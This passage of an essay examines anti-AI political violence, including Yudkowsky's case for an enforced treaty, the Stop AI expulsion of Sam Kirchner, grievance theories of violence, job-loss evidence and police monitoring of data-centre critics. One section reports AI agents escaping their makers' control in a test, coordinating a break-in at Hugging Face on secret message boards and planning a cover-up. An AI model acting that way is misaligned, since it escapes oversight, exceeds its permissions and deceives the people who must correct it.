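Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would kill people everywhere, whichever country built it. A ban therefore has to hold everywhere, which only a treaty enforced by states could achieve. An attack on one company or one executive wouldn't have that effect. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, Google would replace him. If one AI company failed, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. Yudkowsky reckons that stopping 5 percent of AI research would save nobody and would only delay everyone's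 death slightly.

He draws a comparison with nuclear weapons. People in 1945 who feared that the spread of the bomb would end in nuclear war worked for an international system to limit the weapons, and that system slowed their spread. They did not attack uranium mine owners to prove they were sincere.

Anyone who accepted this whole argument would have no reason to attack anybody, but it is long, and some people may know only the book's title. One reader commented on the essay that an attacker probably reasons more crudely, thinking that because Altman is helping to drive the race, acting against him must gain some time. Yudkowsky's point about replacements answers this, but only for someone who has read it.

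Yudkowsky thinks the treaty must be backed by force, including an airstrike on an illegal data centre if diplomacy fails. Opponents have often presented this as a call for violence. He distinguishes the force of law, which people can predict and avoid by obeying, from an individual's violent outburst. The distinction is sound and most people make it every day, but he has to explain it often, which is a disadvantage in a campaign.

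He also refuses to stop issuing warnings, because he thinks society shouldn't let speech about important matters "be held hostage to the whim of any madman". The strength of this defence depends on how great the danger is. If the chance of extinction were only one percent, the expected deaths would still be about 80 million, and a handful of attacks could not justify silence, though they could justify more careful wording.

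The NonZero Newsletter reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, linked the attack to the dark outlook of "the Doomers" and warned that such ideas "do have consequences". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise young, anxious followers even when nobody calls for violence. Lubrano, interviewed for the same article, thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause.

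The most useful advice comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares the fear of catastrophe. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), he asks others who share it to stop calling AI developers "murderers" or "evil", and to stop suggesting that the companies brought violence on themselves, even if they think it is true. He would keep the sentence "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", because it describes cause and effect without blaming a person. His distinction between warnings and accusations is easier to apply than Abrams's contrast between facts and fear, and it rules out the statements that give listeners somebody to hate.

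Mowshowitz also collected posts by supporters of faster AI development, who mocked the campaigners as cowards and said they would turn violent if they really believed what they said. Soares answered that "high stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones". The people posting the taunts were spreading the same idea that the campaigners' critics claim to fear, that a grave enough danger calls for violence.

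### Stop AI and Sam Kirchner

Stop AI had faced a case of its own five months before the attack on Altman's home. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group in 2024, after Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's separate American organisation, threw them out. They wanted to use illegal civil disobedience and she did not. Members of Stop AI blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and some, including Kirchner, were facing trial for it.

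In November 2025, Kirchner assaulted a member of Stop AI who would not give him access to the group's money, according to a statement by the group reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. He also renounced nonviolence, and the member feared that he might buy a weapon and use it on people who work at AI companies. Stop AI kept the money from him, expelled him and warned the police. It also warned OpenAI, which told employees to stay inside. Callers told the police that he had threatened to "murder people" at the company's offices. No attack followed. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in July 2026, so these remain allegations.

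Weiss-Blatt responded to the episode in Techdirt with *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*. A founder of an avowedly nonviolent group had apparently given up on nonviolence despite his colleagues' commitment to it. But people who shared his fears about AI noticed the change and reported him within days. The same change in someone alone at home might have gone unnoticed, so the episode supports PauseAI's claim about the value of having others around.

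However, a group that expels someone can no longer calm him down. The man accused of attacking Altman's home had once asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He was told firmly that it would, and he stopped posting there. The rule protected the forum, but there is no sign that it changed his mind.

### After the break-ins of July 2026

Abrams asked for facts instead of fear on 6 July 2026, before events that made the two harder to tell apart. Later that month, OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had escaped the company's control during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reports that independent investigators found about 1,200 agents had coordinated the break-in on secret message boards they had built, and had planned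 how to cover it up. Anthropic and Meta then admitted that their agents had broken into other companies.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years.

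The break-ins support part of the warning, because they show that AI agents can escape their makers' control, cooperate and try to hide what they have done. They don't show that AI could kill everybody, and as Futrelle notes, the agents displayed no superhuman intelligence. Still, an accurate news report can now make the threat seem credible without an executive's rhetoric, so asking people to stick to the facts will not calm them as much as it might have in June.

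The same events may have made lawful action look more promising. Coxon's resignation led to new demands for regulation in Washington. Yudkowsky had already written in April that politicians were more sensible than he had once expected. His example was a proposed national ban on new data centres, whose sponsors added a limit on chip exports after he criticised it for ignoring other countries. Although he is as frightened as anyone, he evidently thinks he can still influence politics.

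### Warnings as advertising

Other critics of the industry think everyone in this argument takes the warnings too seriously. They see talk of extinction as a way of selling AI.

Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, start from the idea of a moral panic, in which public outrage about a group far exceeds the harm it does. Usually the authorities and the press stir up such a panic about outsiders. They argue that with AI, the heads of the leading companies and their investors spread alarm about their own products and profit from it. When these people announce that a technology could destroy civilisation, they also assure the public that it is immensely powerful, and therefore worth a great deal of money. Meanwhile, people pay less attention to harms that are already happening, such as the strain data centres put on local power and water.

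Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, complains that journalists rarely question the warnings, because they assume that the people who build AI know best. Maréchal argues that SpaceX's pitch to investors depends on the claim that the industry is about to create superhuman AI. Wallens (2026), in *The End of the World As We (Don't) Know It*, asks why companies that think extinction is near don't shut their systems down.

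An unflattering answer to Wallens's question is that each company expects the others to carry on without it, so a sincere person could keep building something he fears. That doesn't prove that any particular executive is sincere.

The advertising theory also fits some speakers better than others. Executives gain when investors believe AI is powerful. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom was warning about superintelligence in 2014, before today's AI companies had anything to sell. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon gave up his job. If fear of extinction were simply good for business, OpenAI's policy chief would have little reason to complain about doomers. The companies probably want people to think AI is powerful without concluding that somebody should stop it.

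Critics of the warnings also face accusations about money. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the idea that AI warnings are a "psyop", because they want to avoid regulation. He concedes that well-funded groups are promoting the warnings too. These accusations don't settle whether the danger is real, since a claim can help sell a product and still be true.

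If Luccioni and LaCroix are right, someone who attacks an AI company because he fears extinction has believed the company's own advertising. They also argue that describing AI as an independent agent hides the people and companies that make the decisions. This resembles Veilleux-Lepage's accountability gap, except that he thinks the gap comes from how AI systems work, while they think the way people talk about AI helps to create it.

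### Where Abrams and Veilleux-Lepage differ

The warnings that worry Abrams and the evangelism that worries Veilleux-Lepage often come from the same people. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* points out that after the attack on Altman's home, he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" in a blog post that itself described AI in existential terms. In 2015, he called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

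The promise of powerful AI and the warning of catastrophe can also strengthen each other. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that the manifesto in the Altman case quoted both Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and his estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Only a very powerful AI could threaten everyone, so a reader who believes the promise will find the warning easier to believe.

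The disagreement between Abrams and Veilleux-Lepage is therefore narrower than it first appears, especially since Abrams argued in June that stronger democracy would reduce the violence. Abrams is mainly concerned with people who think there is no time left for politics, while Veilleux-Lepage's remark is about people who think politics will make no difference however much time there is.

Abrams and Veilleux-Lepage would want different changes to the same speech. An executive who cut the passage about extinction but still called AI unstoppable would do what Abrams asks without addressing Veilleux-Lepage's complaint. If he kept the passage but added that governments could prevent the disaster, much as Sun advises for job losses, he would address that complaint, though Abrams might still find him too frightening. The second speech is probably safer, and the first would be dishonest from an executive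 who believes the warning.

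## The view that unanswered harms are the cause

Three months before his remark about AI evangelism, Veilleux-Lepage published a theory in CTC Sentinel that deals mostly with harms people suffer rather than what they hear. In this theory, people lose a job, a benefit or a relative, they can't find out who was responsible, and no regulator, court or politician puts it right. He thinks this may lead to violence in a few cases.

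Veilleux-Lepage begins by objecting that researchers in his field mostly ask how terrorists use AI or might use it in future, and how the authorities could use it against them. He borrows the objection from the scholar Isabelle Duyvesteyn, who criticised terrorism researchers for making too much of dynamite. Dynamite helped assassins, but it also transformed mining and construction, so studying only the bombs would miss most of its effect on society. Small Wars Journal's *Artificial Intelligence and the Structural Drivers of Political Violence* (2026) draws the same contrast for AI. Other researchers describe how violent people use the technology, while Veilleux-Lepage describes how it affects the conditions that lead people to violence.

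### Nine grievances in three domains

At the July panel he spoke of nine grievances. The Program on Extremism's summary includes only some of them, and the others come from the April article. The total is nine if loss of community and loss of identity are counted separately. For each grievance, the last column of the table gives the closest of Lubrano's three fears, which are fear for livelihoods (material), for identity and ties (ontological) and for survival (existential).

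| Domain | Grievances | Nearest dimension in Lubrano |
|---|---|---|
| Economic order | Lost jobs; concentrated wealth; environmental costs | Material |
| State and institutional power | Failure to govern AI; surveillance and killing by states; the risk of catastrophe | Existential for catastrophe, partly ontological for surveillance |
| Social and personal life | Loss of community; loss of identity; direct injury | Ontological |

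The economic grievances concern who loses and who profits from AI. Earlier automation mostly hurt manual and mid-skilled workers in particular towns. AI may do the same to junior staff in law, finance and consulting, and Veilleux-Lepage thinks they will lose status as well as income. He cites Noam Gidron and Peter Hall, who found that people's sense of their own standing predicts support for the radical right better than their material position does. A copywriter whose employer replaces her with a chatbot may conclude that her skill was never worth much. A few companies collect most of the gains, while towns with data centres face higher electricity prices and strained water supplies for the benefit of distant shareholders.

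He cites a March 2026 NBC poll as a sign that the threat to jobs shapes opinion. People aged 18 to 34 gave AI a net favourability of −44, while men over 50 gave it +2. He may be right about the reason, but the two groups differ in many other ways, so the poll can't show that the threat to jobs explains the gap.

Some people with grievances about the state think governments are failing to control AI, while others object that governments are using it on them. His gravest example of such use is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark about 37,000 Palestinians for killing, with a human operator taking 20 seconds to authorise each one. The army denies that any kill list exists. Surveillance at home angers both the far left and the far right, which is one reason he doesn't expect a single ideology to dominate the issue. He also counts the fear of extinction as a grievance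 about the state, because it depends on the belief that governments are too slow or too compromised to prevent the disaster.

The remaining grievances concern private life. Veilleux-Lepage argues that social media feeds have taken over much of the role families and schools once had in forming teenagers' identities, and that isolated people have fewer ties to hold them back from an extremist movement. AI can also harm people directly. In 2024 a 14-year-old boy killed himself after long conversations with a companion chatbot. A parent or partner may want revenge for such a death, though this boy's mother sued the company and nothing suggests that she sought revenge outside the law.

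AI can create a grievance, as when a chatbot harms a child. It can amplify an existing one, for instance by making very rich people richer. It can also give vague resentments a focus, so that people angry about rents, bosses and politicians all become angry about the same data centre. Only the grievances AI created would disappear if AI did. Someone whose anger at the rich had settled on an AI company might otherwise have directed it at a bank.

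In this theory, violence depends on how a person experiences a harm, and an imagined harm can lead to violence just as a real one can. In 2020, for example, people attacked phone masts because they believed that 5G signals were spreading COVID-19. Including imagined harms makes the theory more realistic, but also harder to distinguish from a theory about the effects of talk, because what people have heard then matters too.

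### Where he departs from Lubrano

Veilleux-Lepage built the framework on Lubrano's work, but he writes about AI alone, whereas Lubrano treats it as one technology among many. He expects violence from people outside the anarchist, eco-extremist and eco-fascist milieus. He also adds the accountability gap, which isn't in Lubrano's study of movements.

These changes lead to a different view of who might become violent. Lubrano traces the violence to existential fear, whereas Veilleux-Lepage thinks any of the nine grievances could lead to violence if it goes unanswered. On this view, even a warehouse worker who only wanted his job back could become violent. He would be closer to a Luddite than to an eco-fascist, and a decent settlement might have stopped him.

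The two men have similar views on the role of government. According to AlterNet, Lubrano told the Guardian that when authorities don't care enough to regulate, "people affected are going to take action".

### A refused claim with nobody to blame

Suppose a man with a bad back applies for a disability benefit and an algorithm rejects his claim. He rings the clerk who sent the letter, but she only passed on the result and can't explain it. Her manager says the software made the assessment. The company that sold the software says it followed the agency's specification. Its engineers chose the cut-off score months earlier and have never heard of him. The politician who ordered the system wanted quicker decisions and less fraud, and never asked anyone to refuse this claim. None of these people decided to refuse him, though they all contributed to the refusal. He can appeal, but he may need a lawyer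 he can't afford.

Research on political violence suggests that discontented people are much more likely to mobilise when they have somebody to blame. No person refused the man's claim, so Veilleux-Lepage expects his anger to shift to a substitute. This may be the clerk, the official who defends the system on television, the head of a famous AI company that had nothing to do with the case, or a data centre he drives past. Even so, almost no one in his position would act on that anger.

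If he blames the clerk, she is in what Madeleine Elish, a researcher on technology and society, calls a "moral crumple zone", where the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they could hardly have prevented. Veilleux-Lepage distinguishes this misplaced responsibility from his own idea, which describes a situation in which no one is the right person to hold responsible.

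He also claims that the gap sets AI apart from earlier technologies, which seems too strong. Bureaucracies followed rulebooks long before they used software, and a clerk could always say that she hadn't written the rules. In John Steinbeck's 1939 novel *The Grapes of Wrath*, a farmer who is about to lose his house to a tractor wants to shoot whoever is responsible. The driver tells him that the orders come from a bank, and that the bank gets its orders from somewhere in the East. AI probably makes such situations more common, and it can make them worse, because a clerk with a rulebook could at least show people which rule they had failed to meet.

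### The tempo problem

The man with the bad back might get justice in the end. A court might order the agency to explain its decisions, or a new law might give him the right to a human assessment. But this could take years, and in the meantime the agency may use the same software on thousands of other people.

Societies usually absorb a new technology through regulators, labour law, schools, welfare and the courts, all of which adjust slowly. AI has spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within months of its launch in November 2022, whereas electricity took decades to reach nearly every American home. Stanford's AI Index found that 78 percent of organisations used AI in 2024, up from 55 percent a year earlier. Veilleux-Lepage told the July panel that the spread of the car, the telephone and the internet "pales in comparison", according to The National.

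In his theory, speed can lead to violence indirectly, by making people believe that the lawful routes are closed. He regards that belief as the most consistent precondition for violence in the older research. He finds some support in the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s. In 1977, French police killed one protester and wounded more than 100 at the site of the Superphénix reactor, and part of a largely peaceful movement then turned to sabotage.

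The history of social media shows how long people can wait for redress. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a plaintiff who started using Instagram at age six. It was the first American verdict to hold such companies liable for the design of their platforms, and it came 30 years after Congress passed Section 230, the law that shields them from liability for what their users post.

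But the adoption figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they mostly count people and companies that chose to use AI, and someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe isn't harmed by it. The theory requires harm to be spreading faster than remedies, which is harder to measure. Slow institutions also differ from closed ones, since people may wait patiently for a legislature that is visibly working on a bill but lose patience with one that has told them to stop asking.

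### Whether the jobs are disappearing

The most recent evidence on jobs comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that wants to help workers adapt to AI. The report found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. These workers are mostly "not being hired in the first place," the researchers wrote, rather than being laid off.

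Researchers can't directly count jobs that were never created, so the total depends heavily on the trend they choose. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Gad Levanon, the chief economist of the Burning Glass Institute, had earlier estimated twice the number. He extended the growth rate from 2015 to 2019, which was 1.9 percent a year in the office industries he looked at. A trend that starts in 2005 includes the slump after the 2008 financial crisis, which probably explains part of the difference.

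The cause is also uncertain. Irwin and Brown note that the researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. The pattern among beginners points more clearly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

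A US Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired*, uses payroll records to compare industries state by state. In the 20 percent of these state-level industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after the launch of ChatGPT, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The drop began immediately, though few companies can have reorganised their work around a chatbot in its first months. Interest rates were also rising steeply, so AI may have deepened a decline that something else started.

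*What is really happening to jobs*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, concludes that AI's effect on total employment is probably small, though AI may be part of the reason new graduates are struggling. That agrees with what Anthropic's head of economics found in July. Some young people who want office jobs have very likely been harmed.

This kind of harm fits Veilleux-Lepage's theory in one respect. A graduate who applies for 200 jobs and hears nothing has no manager to confront or dismissal to challenge, and no one decided to keep her out of work. But she also cannot know that AI was the reason, so she might blame the economy, her university or herself and form no grievance against AI.

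### Lobbying, state laws and trust

Veilleux-Lepage's argument about closed channels relies on the journalist Brian Merchant, who documented OpenAI's part in a lobbying campaign for a ten-year ban on state AI laws and its work against a California bill on AI and children's safety. Veilleux-Lepage argues that voters who support a rule and then watch lobbyists defeat it are not paranoid to think the system is shut. Abrams adds that some of the largest technology companies spent a combined $50 million on federal lobbying in nine months before the 2026 midterm elections. Their lobbying spending has nearly doubled since 2020.

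The federal government has taken the companies' side on several points. Trump revoked Biden-era AI rules on the first day of his second term, and later issued an executive order against state restrictions on AI. The White House has also proposed a national framework that would override many state laws. Its supporters want to spare developers from having to follow up to 50 different sets of rules, which is a reasonable aim. If Congress passed strong national rules, people would have a better way to get harms addressed than they have now. But if the federal government blocks state laws before writing its own, people will lose one way to get harms addressed without gaining another.

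Americans don't expect much help from the government or AI companies. Abrams cites polls in which 17 percent trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time, 31 percent trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, and 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. The last figure comes from a survey by Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to understate it. Trust in government has been falling for decades, so AI can't have caused most of the decline, but in Veilleux-Lepage's terms it has amplified an old grievance.

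Insiders share some of this pessimism. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary and co-founder of RAISE US, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with job losses from AI, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (2026). Her own organisation works mainly with states and employers. It began with more than $500 million, and *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among the organisation's main partners. Some of the companies that people blame are therefore taking part in a response, though a training scheme does not give people a say in what those companies do.

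People can also take their complaints to state governments and Congress. By June, fourteen states were considering pauses on data centre construction, and New York has since adopted one. Members of both parties have sponsored an AI bill in the House of Representatives. The claim that nobody will listen is therefore wrong for the country as a whole, although it may be true in some counties.

Low trust is also a poor measure of despair, since distrust can lead people to attend council meetings and vote. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) offers more relevant evidence for the theory. Its researchers collected anti-AI posts and found widespread frustration with the apparent indifference of companies and governments, along with a small but growing number of violent comments. In the Spanish region of Aragon, where American companies are building a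 cluster of data centres, residents seem angrier with their elected officials than with the companies. People who post angrily about AI aren't typical of the public, but their complaint matches the one Veilleux-Lepage describes.

### What the theory doesn't claim

Veilleux-Lepage presents this as a theory, based on historical analogies, studies of other movements and a few early cases related to AI. He did not test it on a dataset, and he doesn't predict when violence will happen or how much there will be. Most of his material comes from North America, Britain and Western Europe, and he expects grievances to develop differently in China, India and the Gulf states. In reply to the base-rate problem, he claims only that such grievances are necessary for the violence.

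The claim that attackers must have a grievance is hard to test. One attacker without a grievance would refute it, but such a person is hard to imagine, because the nine grievances cover so much of modern life that almost everyone has at least one, and imagined injuries count too. A fairer test would compare towns where residents had a real say over a data centre with similar towns where they had none. If Veilleux-Lepage is right, threats against officials should be rarer where residents had a say. Researchers could collect that evidence, and it would be more informative than another list of grievances.

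### An industry with famous leaders

The claim of an accountability gap, that AI harms people without an identifiable culprit, is also odd for an industry whose leaders are household names. Many people could identify a culprit. The Soufan Center, for example, calls Altman "the personification of AI's rapid integration across society".

Veilleux-Lepage has a good answer for the refused benefit claim. The claimant may know Altman's name, but Altman didn't refuse his claim. Fame makes it easier to shift blame to someone who had no part in the decision, as the theory predicts.

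The answer works less well for the two incidents of April 2026, because in neither case did blame need to move from an absent person to a visible one. The councillor in Indianapolis had publicly backed a data centre. If the note left at his door gives the motive, the gunman blamed someone who had taken part in the decision. Altman runs a company that is trying to build very powerful AI. A person who fears extinction and blames him may be wrong about the danger, and is certainly wrong if he thinks violence will help, but he is blaming someone who makes the decisions.

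Veilleux-Lepage also says that concentrated wealth gives people a visible, nameable target, and that such targets have historically made violence more likely. This creates a tension in the theory, because he expects violence both when people can see who is responsible and when they can't. Each may be true in some cases, but then the gap doesn't explain why one grievance leads to violence and another doesn't.

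He sometimes seems to use the term more loosely. At the panel he said that New York's pause on data centres, with its published studies of water use and environmental effects, "helps to narrow the accountability gap". Residents get an answer from such studies, but they don't learn of a hidden decision-maker, since everyone already knows who issues building permits. On this reading, the gap is between people who are harmed and people who can be made to answer for the harm, and it can be wide even when everyone knows who those responsible are.

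The looser version survives the objection. It also better fits Veilleux-Lepage's clearest recent illustration, the killing in December 2024 of Brian Thompson, head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare. Anyone could look up who ran the company, but patients found it much harder to make an insurer justify refusing to pay for treatment. The looser version is more likely to be true, though it is less original because it is close to the old idea that people rebel when nobody listens to them.

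### What is left for executives' talk

If unanswered harm is the main cause, most of the danger would remain even if executives stopped making predictions. People's anger might grow if the companies went quiet but kept lobbying.

The talk would still matter in the ways the framework allows. At the panel, Veilleux-Lepage accused executives of "inflaming" grievances, which his April article calls amplification. Their talk can also give a grievance its focus, and the figures on missing jobs suggest that this matters more than he allows. When a harm is hard to trace, its victims depend more on other people to tell them where it came from. The graduate with 200 unanswered applications doesn't know why nobody hired her. When Amodei says that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, he offers her an explanation that points to him, among others. He may be right, and she may be better off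 knowing.

An executive who describes himself as an author of the biggest change in human history also makes himself easier to blame for parts of it he didn't cause. Modesty about his own role might protect him better than optimism about the technology. His forecast of mass unemployment would also sound more like a warning than a threat if his company were asking for rules that would bind it rather than lobbying against regulation.

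The two explanations predict different attackers. If harm from AI causes the violence, most attackers should have lost something to AI or be close to someone who has. If talk about AI causes it, some attackers should be people whom AI has barely affected but who have read a great deal about what it is going to do.

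## The dispute over treating "anti-tech extremism" as a security threat

American police and intelligence agencies were writing about anti-technology extremism well before the July panel. In May 2026 Wired reported on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and fusion centres, where federal, state and local police share intelligence. Gizmodo's *The Feds and Law Enforcement Are Worried AI Backlash Could Turn Into* pointed out that a terrorist threat could also give an administration friendly to AI a convenient reason to watch data-centre protesters.

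### What the analysts wrote

The best-known passage comes from New York City's Intelligence and Counterterrorism Bureau, one of the agencies named in Computing's *US agencies cite 'anti-tech extremism' amid AI backlash*. The bureau's analysts thought AI might create a "chaotic atmosphere" over the next five years, and that large protests could then "devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity". Turning Point's *US Law Enforcement Prepares for “Anti-Tech” Unrest* (2026) quotes the passage and adds that the term "anti-tech extremism" recurs in the documents but had not yet appeared in public materials.

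The passage is a forecast and doesn't define which beliefs or acts would make someone an anti-tech violent extremist. The closest existing definition is for "domestic violent extremist", a term the FBI and Homeland Security have for years used for someone who pursues political or social goals through unlawful force or violence. Their standard wording adds that activism and strong rhetoric alone may not count. By that definition, a resident who shouts at a council meeting is not an extremist. But the shorter label "anti-tech extremism" leaves out "violent", and analysts also have to decide what to look for before any violence happens.

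The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026) published extracts from a bulletin by the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion centre within the Philadelphia Police Department. Its analysts wrote that domestic violent extremists were "likely interested in targeting" AI data centres in the region. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philly police said anti-AI posts on social media suggest data centers could* (2026), the analysts had only "medium confidence" in the threat and admitted that they knew of no specific plans. The newspaper could not independently verify the bulletin, which appears to date from 4 December 2025. A police spokesman declined to discuss it but defended such assessments in general.

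The analysts relied on news articles, one journal article and Homeland Security reports on public internet posts. Some of the posts were menacing. Users of an online image board had discussed ways to disable data centres, and white supremacists had agitated against them. Other examples are hard to take seriously. An anonymous blogger had called for a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and illustrated it with a cartoon of an old computer full of arrows. Someone else had shared a meme about feeling morally obliged to sabotage data centres. The Intercept found other copies of the meme that did not refer to a particular building, although commenters on the local copy had mentioned a specific site.

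The most contested passage lists signs that the threat is growing:

- "more disruptive First Amendment activity" against data centres
- small acts of vandalism
- online calls to boycott or protest against local data centres
- "extensive criticism of higher utility bills"

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and peaceful assembly. Vandalism is a crime, and "more disruptive" activity might include blocking a road, but calling for a boycott and complaining about an electricity bill are plainly lawful.

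The US Capitol Police, who protect Congress, wrote a more cautious note in April 2026. Klippenstein published extracts from it in *New Intel Bureau Eyes AI Data Center Critics*. The force's intelligence bureau described recent threats and attacks that it linked to anger about data centres, and predicted that AI policies would continue to raise concerns for public officials. It also said it was "not investigating any data center-motivated threats to Members of Congress". Its analysts cited the 2021 arrest of a man charged with trying to blow up a data centre in Virginia, and wrote a page about threats to Altman, whom the Capitol Police have no duty to protect.

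### The case for watching

The agencies have a serious argument. The Philadelphia analysts predicted an escalation four months before the attacks on the homes of Altman and the Indianapolis councillor. They expected attacks on data centres rather than homes, but they were right that the threat was growing.

Police can't prevent a crime if they start investigating only after it happens. Sam Kirchner's colleagues in Stop AI warned police about him, but a man who posts threats online on his own may have no colleagues to report him. An analyst may be the only person reading his posts who intends to act on them.

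Reading public posts is also much less intrusive than searching a house. The Capitol Police quoted two alarming posts, one of which warned politicians to expect more gunfire if they kept voting for data centres, but judged that neither was an actionable threat. A defender of the agencies could fairly say that the system worked, since analysts read something frightening and didn't overreact. The Philadelphia spokesman, Sgt Eric Gripp, said his centre's assessments are meant to provide awareness, "not to characterize lawful activity or constitutionally protected speech as criminal conduct".

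The agencies lack evidence that this kind of monitoring works. Neither the Philadelphia extracts nor the Capitol Police note mentions an attack on AI that analysts prevented by reading posts. Such successes may be secret, and anti-AI violence is so new that there has been little to prevent. But the argument for monitoring depends on analysts being able to tell dangerous posts from the rest, and the *Dune* example gives little reason to think they can.

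### The case against

Paul Hetznecker, a civil-rights lawyer in Philadelphia, told the Intercept that the bulletin treats "legitimate, popular political concerns" as a breeding ground for something sinister. He hoped it would not discourage people from discussing what data centres do to their communities. Even if the police never contact them, a mother who worries about a data centre beside her child's school or a union organiser planning a picket may keep quiet after reading that police connect such protests with extremism.

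Complaints about data centres are also very poor evidence of danger. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans oppose having an AI data centre built near them. Even if every future attacker were among them, someone who opposes a nearby data centre would be only about 1.4 times as likely to be an attacker as a random adult (1 divided by 0.7), and the random adult's chance is already close to zero. The analysts might reply that they were measuring the general level of anger in the region, not judging individuals. That is a better argument, but an officer who receives the bulletin still has to decide which angry people to look at.

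Veilleux-Lepage's own theory could lead a hurried analyst to make the same mistake by treating each of the nine grievances it describes as a reason for suspicion. These include economic grievances such as high electricity prices, and the Philadelphia analysts treated complaints about those prices as a warning sign.

*Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, is more concerned with politics than with bad statistics. It argues that the label turns many separate concerns, about water, jobs, surveillance and corporate power, into a single obstacle to progress. Artists who sue over copyright and teachers who doubt that AI improves education have little in common with each other, and even less with an arsonist. On this view, calling their opposition extreme is a quick way to avoid answering it. Tom's Hardware's *Leaks reveal US authorities concerned about the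 rise of ‘anti-tech extremists’* reports a related fear that the authorities will end up treating peaceful opposition as a crime.

Fusion centres have given people reason for such fears by warning local police about Black Lives Matter protesters and opponents of oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included anti-fracking activists. Such labels have also reached the courts in Georgia, where affidavits against opponents of a police training centre outside Atlanta described them as domestic violent extremists. In a letter to Homeland Security, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund (2023) argued that the department's own communications had lent this label some legitimacy. One of the department's reports had called the protesters "militants". The Fund conceded that a small part of the protest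 activity may have involved minor offences such as property damage.

Some civil-liberties lawyers think the danger has grown under the current administration. *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* (Patel, 2026), written for the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that a presidential order has turned the police cooperation built after September 2001 against the president's political opponents. *How Local Cops Are Running With Trump's NSPM-7 Attacks on Antifa* (Sledge, 2026) describes local police accusing a legal-assistance group that Senator Joseph McCarthy once targeted of belonging to a vast antifa conspiracy. Neither case is about AI, but both suggest how local police might use a loosely defined label.

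The critics go too far when they treat the threat as an invention. Daniel Boguslaw, the journalist who obtained the Capitol Police note, argued in an interview with Hedges (2026), *How the Trump Admin. Is Expanding the Definition of 'Terrorism'*, that security agencies need new categories of threat to sustain themselves. Agencies do have an interest in finding threats, but someone did shoot at the councillor's door. Neither the Intercept nor Klippenstein reports that police arrested or even questioned a peaceful critic because of these documents. The evidence published so far shows surveillance and imprecise language, and the harm to lawful protest is mostly a prediction.

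The prediction deserves attention partly because surveillance could help extremists recruit. Insurrectionary anarchists already talk of a "prison society", and their recruiters could now show a frightened newcomer a police document that lists complaints about electricity bills.

### A map of cameras

A dispute over licence-plate cameras shows how lawful and unlawful opposition can end up in the same police document. Flock Safety makes cameras that record passing cars, and Will Freeman runs DeFlock, a public map of such cameras. In the summer of 2026, fusion centres sent police several bulletins about vandalism of the cameras. 404 Media's *The Government is Monitoring Anti-Flock TikTok and Instagram Accounts* counts a few dozen instances of damage. Analysts in Colorado wrote that people had used the map to find and destroy cameras.

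If that is true, police had good reason to know about the map. But the bulletins also told them about DeFlock's "week of action" in August, a series of marches, information sessions and public meetings. One bulletin listed 11 Florida cities that had signed up. An earlier one accused the DeFlock movement itself of encouraging people to destroy cameras. Freeman denies it ever did, and says other people have used its name without permission. He also says lawful campaigning has led to the cancellation of more than 100 camera contracts.

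On his account, the campaign was winning by political means. Someone told that the police are watching the public meetings might reasonably doubt that those means are still open, and Veilleux-Lepage thinks this is the doubt that most often comes before violence.

### What reporters found at Anthropic

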